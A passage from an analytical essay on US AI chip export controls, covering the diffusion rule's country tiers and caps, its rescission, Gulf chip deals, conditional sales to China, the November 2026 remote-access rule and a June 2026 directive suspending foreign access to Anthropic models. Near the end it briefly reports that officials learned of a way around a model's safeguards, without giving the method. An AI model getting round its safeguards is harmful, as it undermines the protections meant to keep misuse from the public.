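Small orders fell outside this system. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and give advance notice of any shipment of about 200 chips or more. Buyers from Tier 3 and sales through distributors did not qualify for the exception.

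These shipments did not count toward the cap, because BIS counted only the chips it had licensed. Each corporate group also had its own allowance, so thirty unrelated companies that each took the full amount would together receive 807 million TPP in one year, slightly more than the cap allowed the whole country in three. The cap was therefore a poor limit on a Tier 2 country's total computing power, but it was better suited to preventing any one unapproved buyer from assembling a very large cluster.

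BIS made other exceptions to protect ordinary trade. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, including many gaming chips, could go to Tier 2 countries without a licence. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as they did not use them to train models. A packaging plant in Malaysia could therefore process chips for customers elsewhere without those chips counting towards Malaysia's cap.

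### Ways to obtain more

A country that needed more chips than its cap allowed could seek a larger cap, have its companies approved individually, or host a company from Tier 1.

| Route | Who could use it | Amount, in H100s | Used the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assurances | Tier 2 governments | Up to 100,000 for the country | Raised it |
| National validated end user | Companies based outside Tier 3 | 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
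| Universal validated end user | Companies based in Tier 1 or with a parent there | Up to 7% of the company's own computing power in any one country outside Tier 1 | No |

#### An agreement between governments

A Tier 2 government could promise to protect advanced chips in a way that suited American national security. In return, the United States could raise the country's cap by up to 100 per cent. With the full increase, the cap would be 1.58 billion TPP. The Brazilian order for 20,000 chips would take up 20 per cent of it, and the second company's 35,000 would also fit.

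The State and Commerce Departments led these talks. An exporter that wanted to exceed a country's cap could name foreign officials for the departments to approach. The rule did not specify what a government had to promise, and the United States could refuse to raise the cap even if the government agreed to everything American officials asked. The White House described the offer more broadly, as open to governments that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The inclusion of clean energy, which has little to do with keeping chips out of China, supports the Carnegie Endowment's view that the rule used chip exports as leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions.

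The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reserved part of its country list for governments that had given assurances. That part was still empty in February 2025, according to the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740—Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025).

#### National approval for a company

A company could apply to become a national validated end user, which allowed it to receive chips for its data centres in one named country without a licence for each shipment. It needed a separate approval for every other country. Its allocation rose over time:

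| Period | Allocation per company and country, in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips did not count against the national cap. Several approved companies could operate in the same country. Three in Brazil, for example, could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, more than nineteen times the cap of 50,000. Company approvals therefore mattered far more to a Tier 2 country with large ambitions than the cap, which dominated discussion of the rule.

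BIS set the allocations to keep an approved company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size that BIS expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Diversion risk cannot fully explain this limit, because a company had to meet demanding security conditions before receiving any allocation. BIS could reply that some risk remains even with a careful recipient, and that a later leak does less harm. But the delay also kept Tier 2 companies behind American ones, however well they guarded their chips.

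#### Hosting a company from Tier 1

Universal validated end users received one approval that covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. Only companies based in Tier 1, or with an ultimate parent there, could apply. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

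An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could thus put up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, including up to 70,000 in Brazil, which is more than Brazil's entire national cap. Brazilian customers could rent these chips, and the country would gain some investment and jobs. But Brazil would have little control over the chips, because the American company would own them and answer to BIS for their use.

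### The conditions for approval

Both kinds of approved company had to meet broadly the same conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws, lists them in 19 numbered paragraphs.

Many of the conditions concerned the physical and digital security of the data centre. It had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's security programme for cloud services, and an assessor accredited under that programme had to attest to this each year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The company had to be able to detect tampering and have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not specify who might seize them. If it meant the host government, a company might have had to choose between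 keeping its American approval and obeying a lawful order from its own state.

A national applicant also had to explain how it would prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested timing how long a signal took to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby. All approved companies had to report their chips twice a year and open their records and facilities to American inspection. Those with national approval also had to list their current customers.

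Ownership conditions were meant to keep out Chinese and other Tier 3 influence. The company could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, including joint research. It had to report investments and loans from Tier 3 companies, apart from very small stakes in firms listed on a Tier 1 stock exchange. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3, and on equipment that the US communications regulator considers a security threat, including Huawei's. The Emirati company G42 had already taken similar steps in a separate deal.

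Most of these requirements concerned how safely a company would handle the chips. But another required the company to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American investor. A Brazilian company would have had to apply these restrictions even to deals that involved none of the controlled chips.

The personnel rules based access to the data centre on a person's employment history rather than citizenship. Anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, army or intelligence service, or for a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could not have unescorted access. People who had worked for other Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

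An approved company also needed a good record on human rights or a credible plan to respect them. It had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive genetic collection or other repression of democracy. If BIS told the company that a particular military or intelligence service posed an unacceptable risk, the company could not let its chips support that service. The wording did not exempt the services of the company's own country. The rule could have barred a Tier 2 government's police or spies from using an approved data centre, though it did not require that government to change its laws.

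### Who decided and who could appeal

BIS decided on company approvals after a review with other departments. It aimed to decide a complete universal application within 30 days, and it could not demand anything beyond the published conditions before granting the first approval. National applications had no deadline, and a national applicant "may be subject to other requirements" depending on the country and on American security and foreign policy concerns.

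The requirements for Tier 1 companies were therefore fixed, but BIS could add to those for Tier 2 companies. A Tier 2 company that met every published condition still could not count on approval. Britain kept similar discretion in 1902, when it told China that the end of its consular courts would depend on "other considerations" besides legal reform. American officials had a better reason for flexibility than Britain did, since smuggling routes change and countries differ in how well they police them.

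A company's chances of approval also depended on its government. One passage in the rule required an arrangement between that government and the United States for national approval, while another stated only that BIS might seek assurances first. If either government later ended such an arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

The diffusion rule set out no appeal against a refusal. A refused company could still apply for ordinary licences within the national cap, and the refusal placed no new restrictions on it. The general export regulations also let a person directly harmed by a BIS decision ask the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau to reconsider. This might have helped a refused company, although the appeal would have gone to the same agency. The procedure does not cover challenges to regulations, and a country's tier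 was part of a regulation, so a government unhappy with its tier could only submit a comment or lobby through diplomatic channels.

Confidentiality would have made unfair treatment hard to detect. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, information about licence applications stays private unless a senior Commerce official approves its release. BIS planned to publish each country's total and the names of approved companies, but an outsider could not have used these lists to compare a rejected applicant with an accepted one.

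### What a government could change by its own conduct

A Tier 2 government could improve its chances of getting more chips by giving assurances, which might double its cap, and by making the arrangement with Washington that its companies might need. Better policing of smuggling would have strengthened its case in both negotiations. Its companies could also do a lot, since they largely controlled their own ownership, equipment and security. None of these steps guaranteed more chips.

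A company based in a Tier 2 country could not become a universal validated end user, even if its security was better than that of an approved American rival. Approved companies, wherever they were based, needed separate permission from BIS to train the most advanced models in a Tier 2 country, but they could run such models there, offer access to them and make limited adjustments to them. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Washington research institute CSIS, compares Tier 2 countries to airline passengers who can upgrade to business class but never to first.

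To remove these limits, a country had to join Tier 1. The rule contained no procedure for applying, so a government that believed it met both of the stated tests had no way to make BIS examine its case. BIS promised to review the size of the allocations every year but made no such promise about the country lists. It could have added a country to Tier 1 at any time by amending the regulation, so Tier 2 was not necessarily permanent.

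The limits still left Tier 2 countries considerable room. BIS intended even the ordinary national cap to let them develop any model short of the most advanced. But a country could not join the leaders in AI by its own efforts.

The rule gave Tier 3 countries no way to move up. They could leave the tier only if the United States removed them from the embargo list, for reasons that might have nothing to do with computing. Haiti faced the same presumption of denial as China, although it was not seen as a potential rival in AI.

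Eligibility for universal approval depended on where a company or its ultimate parent was based. A Brazilian data-centre business could therefore have become eligible by selling itself to an American or Japanese owner, but Brazil would have stayed in Tier 2, with no comparable way to leave it.

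## The end of the diffusion rule and the controls that followed

Governments and chip sellers argued against the AI diffusion rule for much of the 120 days before its compliance date. Most of the governments objected more to their own place in the ranking than to ranking countries at all.

### Objections and defences in early 2025

The rule split the European Union, placing ten member states in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, although goods normally move freely among them. A French company that had received chips without a licence would have needed American permission to send them to Warsaw. On the day BIS released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the limits on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits would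 serve American interests too.

Poland had a particularly strong complaint. It hosted about 10,000 American troops and spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision incomprehensible. His criticism was fair, since BIS had published no finding on Poland. Switzerland, which belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, also raised its classification with American officials.

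India's main electronics industry association expected little immediate effect but warned that the cap could delay or shrink the much larger data centres planned for later in the decade. In February 2025 Donald Trump and Narendra Modi promised a joint plan to build large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. The Indian government was therefore already negotiating with the White House while the rule was still open for comment.

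Nvidia opposed the whole rule, and Ned Finkle, a vice president, called it "sweeping overreach" and complained that the Biden administration had drafted it in secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security requirements for data centres but drop the caps, because customers in Tier 2 countries who doubted their American supply might turn to China. Both companies would have sold more without the caps, but Smith's argument does not depend on that, since a buyer planning a data centre for ten years has reason to avoid a supplier whose government has capped exports for three years.

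Anthropic, the AI developer, defended the rule in a submission to the Commerce Department in April 2025 and asked the department to tighten parts of it. It argued that smugglers were already moving chips to China and that the department should lower the number of chips a Tier 2 buyer could obtain without a licence. It also proposed letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since limits on foreign computing clusters would slow some of its rivals. Its point about small orders was sound, because the exemption for them was the easiest part of the rule to abuse.

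### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

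The statement is the plainest official description of the rule as a ranking of states, but it came from political opponents of the officials who wrote the rule, and it included no promise of equal access. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in the same release that the United States would work with "trusted foreign countries" and keep the technology from its adversaries. The administration was giving up the published list but would still distinguish between trusted and untrusted buyers.

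Kessler's instruction to enforcement officials not to enforce the rule took effect at once, but removing the text required a new regulation. BIS promised that regulation and a replacement for the rule, but as Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* noted, it gave no timetable and did not say what the replacement would contain. Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, wrote that the department had removed the caps on countries such as India, Switzerland and Mexico. In practice it had, but the caps stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

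The leftover text confused exporters. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and the diffusion rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed with it (Holland & Knight, 2026). Only on 31 May 2026 did the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirm that the requirement still applied. For a year, lawyers had some room to doubt whether exporters needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, though this was one of the cases American officials worried about most.

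### Chip deals with the Gulf states

Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the announcement. The deals he and American companies made on that trip were the first sign of what the administration preferred over a worldwide rule. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, and the diffusion rule had put both in Tier 2.

| Date | Recipient | Chips | Main terms |
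|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s at first, and several hundred thousand over five years | A commercial agreement that still needed US licences |
| May 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, according to Reuters | The UAE would align its security rules with American ones and invest in data centres in the United States |
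| September 2025 | Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | The equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip | Microsoft would operate the chips under updated safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee |

G42's allowance of 35,000 GB300s was alone larger than the UAE's whole cap would have been under the diffusion rule. The Tier 2 cap of 790 million TPP, divided among 35,000 chips, is about 22,600 TPP per chip, and a GB300 is considerably more powerful than that. The allowance was closer to what the rule's other routes permitted. A company with national approval could have received 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, which is of the same order as 35,000 GB300s.

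The deals differed from the rule mainly in how a country qualified. The Gulf states accepted safeguards comparable to those the rule had set for approved companies, but they also offered money. In March 2025 the UAE had pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States over ten years, and under the May agreement it would pay for American data centres to match those it built at home. This investment helped buy access to chips but did nothing to prevent their diversion, and few other countries could afford to offer as much.

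Announcing an agreement did not guarantee delivery either. The United States first approved chips for American companies in the UAE, and G42 waited six months after the May agreement for its own authorisation. The governments did not publish the full terms, so Indonesia or Brazil could not have worked out from them what a similar arrangement would require.

### Exporting American AI as a package

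In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. The government chooses which packages to support and can then help with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic backing.

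Under the diffusion rule, a Tier 2 government would have had to ask how many chips it could buy. Under the export programme, it may be offered a complete system with American financing. This is more welcome to a country that lacks its own engineers, but it makes the buyer depend on the sellers for more of the system, including the models.

Every package under the programme must still comply with export controls, including licensing requirements. Some American officials can therefore promote a sale to a country while others decide whether to permit it.

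### Conditional sales to China in 2026

A year after the diffusion rule had left China no way to move up, BIS opened a limited route for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales to China and Macau. To qualify, a sale had to meet these main conditions:

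1. The chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, was within these limits. Its newest chips were not.
2. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to customers for use in the United States.
3. The exports would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
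4. An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tested samples there to confirm that the chips performed as the exporter had stated.
5. The buyer screened its own customers to keep out forbidden users, and the applicant listed any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

If Nvidia had shipped 300,000 H200s to American customers, it could have sent at most 150,000 to China and Macau, and only if BIS approved each licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

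The government also took a share of the proceeds. Trump had said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales if the United States received 25 per cent, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country for onward export. The tariff applies to the chips sold to China because they are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing first. Nvidia and AMD had similarly agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips sold in China.

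The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for the rest of the embargoed group, including Haiti and Cuba, and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. An exporter could therefore apply to ship H200s to a data centre in Shanghai on better terms than to a Chinese company's data centre in Jakarta. Officials may have reasoned that they could inspect a direct shipment more easily than a chain of foreign subsidiaries. But the conditions did not require China to change the military and surveillance policies that had led the United States to restrict its chip purchases. Unlike Haiti, China had a market that American companies wanted and an industry that might soon replace them.

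### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the promised replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence" or "SI", the American government's new official term. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

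The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling at the time to respond to reporting that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Trump was also about to meet Xi Jinping, and according to the report, he often takes action on technology before such meetings. These pressures may help explain why the rule took effect before anyone outside the government could comment, though they do not show that the smuggling was imaginary.

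#### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS first removed most of the diffusion rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. In law as well as in practice, companies in Poland, India and Switzerland no longer needed a licence for chips merely because of their location. BIS restored the narrower pre-2025 licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

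Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one far-reaching part of the diffusion rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS had given up its ranking of countries, but it could base a new one on this jurisdiction.

#### Licences for five countries

BIS then required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule's summary describes the five as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", while a later passage calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different tests, because a country can be riskier than average and still safe enough to trade with freely. A government that wants to leave the list would need to know which test applies.

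The Secretary of Commerce may also add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new country licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, explains that the exporter must report monthly on the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and the parties involved. Microsoft can therefore install chips in São Paulo without the country licence that a Brazilian rival there must obtain. Weak Brazilian customs checks would create a diversion risk for both companies' chips, so the exclusion makes more sense if BIS mainly fears that it cannot find or punish foreign owners. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

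#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The next part of the rule applies everywhere, including in former Tier 1 countries, and narrows the old freedom to rent out computing power over the internet. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s:

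12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit. A Malaysian operator that rented 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another to the same Chinese company would not exceed the limit at either site. But if the sites were linked, the total would be 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence. It would also need one if it bought the chips for local customers and took on the Chinese company later. Operators that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

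BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it did not see them as the same kind of threat.

The rule also gave chip designers in countries subject to licensing fewer ways to show that a design falls outside the controls, which made it harder for them to have advanced chips manufactured. This affects countries that hope to avoid the licences by designing their own chips.

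Taken together, the controls treated typical buyers as follows after 19 November 2026:

| Buyer of 1,000 H100s | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Polish company in Poland, with local customers | No |
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | Yes |
| An American company in Brazil, with local customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Brazil | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
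| A Polish company in Poland that will rent them all to a Chinese company | Yes, with case-by-case review |

#### Pressure on governments

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule might face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. The companies involved might be added to the Entity List. The import restrictions would punish a country's exporters of goods such as furniture or soybeans because its government had failed to police American rules on chips. The diffusion rule had offered governments more chips for their cooperation but had not threatened their unrelated trade.

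### How the five countries responded

Singapore responded within a day. It was concerned partly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing. Two Singaporean ministries said that the country was a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law, and that they did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

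AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the ministries were in talks with American officials, including about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The ministries did not dispute the American right to impose the licences. Singapore had joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, in December 2025, but was still put on the list and was now seeking an exception.

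Thailand was even more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. According to Ang, they found unused server racks without processors, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there. The raid is evidence that diversion was a real problem in the region and that Indonesia was already helping to investigate it.

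Malaysia had the most at stake. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres since 2021 at nearly 100 billion dollars. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits to re-export American AI chips in July 2025. On 18 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply with the new rule, but he wanted the United States to clarify the licences and the limits on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially told it the requirements.

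By 1 December the Malaysian position had hardened somewhat. Johari told parliament that the authorities could not enforce the rule properly because they lacked records of who was buying the chips, and The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for the names. On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule leaves little room for that distinction, because it exempts American firms from the country licence but requires a Japanese or Malaysian investor in Johor to apply for one.

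In Brazil, the discussion centred on why the country, the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, was on the list. Queiroz found that the rule named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre that TikTok, the Chinese-founded video service, has planned in the port of Pecém. If so, Brazil was listed more because of one foreign investor than because of anything its customs service did.

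The licences may also affect the Brazilian state. Queiroz notes that the science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on a public supercomputer, which might need thousands of advanced chips. The country licence applies to both public and private buyers, so Brazil could still have to wait for BIS after approving the budget and choosing a supplier.

### Predictability and the chance to object

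On paper, the diffusion rule was more predictable than the November 2026 rule. A Brazilian company could have worked out in advance how BIS would probably treat a large order, and a university that wanted 500 H100s would not have needed a licence. Under the November 2026 rule, both need one, and there is no published figure for how much Brazil can expect to receive. Wang (2026) writes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers face more safeguards.

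But those numbers were useful to a buyer only if they lasted, and the diffusion rule's numbers lasted less than 120 days. Policy on China was no steadier. The United States began requiring licences for one of Nvidia's weaker chips in April 2025, said in July that it would grant them, took a share of the revenue in August and allowed a much stronger chip the following January. Any government that plans to rely on American chips has to allow for such reversals, whether or not there is a published list.

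For most former Tier 2 countries, the change was still an improvement. Poland, for example, has no cap and needs no country licence, so it is better off than it would be in a well-defined lower class. But the Commerce Secretary could add it to the new list without first showing that it had failed any stated test.

It is less clear which system a country could contest more easily, since neither let governments appeal their classification. In principle, the reason for the new list is easier to dispute, because diversion is a question of fact. A country can show that chips are where their owners say they are, but Poland could hardly have proved that its companies belonged to an "ecosystem" that served American security interests. A company refused a licence can also ask BIS to reconsider.

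In practice, the published ranking attracted more effective opposition. It put about 150 countries in the same class on the same day, so they and the chip companies could object to it together. Morrison Foerster records that the May 2025 announcement came amid protests from industry and American partners. The change of government probably mattered more, since the Trump administration was discarding many of its predecessor's policies, but the administration still gave the offence to second-tier countries as one of its reasons for ending the rule.

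The five countries on the new list have fewer allies in the same position, and each has a reason to bargain separately for its own companies' access. They also lack the evidence to dispute the facts. American exporters and BIS hold many of the sales records that Malaysia has requested, and BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. Brazil can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but it would have to answer a suspicion without knowing which company or shipment prompted it.

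## Access to AI models by nationality and by approved list

Besides chips, the AI diffusion rule required licences for the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 H100s that run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. It would reach that figure in a little over three months:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 30,000) ≈ 8.4 million seconds, or about 98 days

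The tiers were stricter for weights than for chips. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), BIS would normally approve licences for weights for Tier 1 and refuse them for everyone else. Tier 2 countries had no national allowance for weights within which a buyer could expect approval. An exception let companies based in Tier 1 keep weights in secure facilities anywhere outside Tier 3. A French company could therefore have run a leading closed model on its own machines in São Paulo, while a Brazilian company there would probably have been refused, even if BIS had approved it to own 320,000 chips. The rule's text, as AGORA reproduces it, required approved companies to store such weights in Tier 1 countries or in facilities that a Tier 1 company owned or operated.

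The Brazilian company could still have used the model over the internet. The rule did not restrict such access unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computers within its own borders.

### Why open weights were exempt

Under US export law, information that anyone can freely obtain and pass on counts as "published" and falls outside the controls. The diffusion rule applied this principle to open-weight models. BIS also gave the policy reason that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong).

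The essay argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, and one further exemption supports this view. A closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open one, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that this threshold would rise automatically as open models advanced. The exemption was sensible, because requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it made the reach of the American control depend partly on what foreign developers chose to publish. If a Chinese laboratory had released a stronger open model, American companies could have exported more of their closed models without a licence.

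BIS never enforced the control on weights and removed it in November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had restricted two models using another method.

### The June 2026 directive

Early in 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of users access to its Mythos model, warning that it was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards.

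On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence for each case, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their own country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access.

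Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the only way to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig points out that separating users by nationality would have been hard. Many people use a model through another company's software, which sends requests automatically, so Anthropic may never learn who typed the question.

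Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things. Accounts of what led to the order differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, while the administration said Amazon had raised concerns that Anthropic had not taken seriously. The letter did not describe the danger in detail, so outsiders could not tell whether these two models were more dangerous than their rivals.

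The legal basis was uncertain too. The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other specialists doubted that it covered access to these models, because customers use them remotely and the regulations do not normally treat remote use as an export.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the order was based on, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and whether open-weight models had the same capability. They also asked what criteria would have to be met to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had skipped the consultation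 and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. A foreign government had little chance of knowing the answers if members of Congress had to ask for them.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the ban.

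The department withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

1. It would look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm.
2. It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
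3. It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### How a ban by nationality differs from a tier

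The diffusion rule had put Britain in Tier 1 and Russia in Tier 3. The June directive put British and Russian civil servants in the same position, since neither were American. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic's account of the directive mentions no exception for the institute.

The directive restricted access by the user's citizenship, not by where a company or its parent was based. This made the ban broader and more personal than a tier, because colleagues in the same American office could have different access.

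The directive also placed no conditions on foreign governments. A Tier 2 country could have improved its access to chips by policing smugglers or making promises to Washington. Canada, which had lost access without doing anything wrong, had no such option in June 2026 because every condition for lifting the ban applied to Anthropic. The ban was therefore harsher than placement in a tier while it lasted, but it put no pressure on Canada to change its laws, its suppliers or its policy towards China.

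Treating all foreigners alike in an emergency has a practical justification. An adversary can use a front company or a stolen account in a friendly country, and officials who think they have found a serious danger may not have time to work out which foreigners they can trust. That argument is fairly good for the first few days but weaker for the letter of 26 June, when the department had already spent two weeks on the problem. The department chose to readmit American institutions and their foreign staff, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while the Canadian government's security specialists could not.

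### The reaction in allied countries

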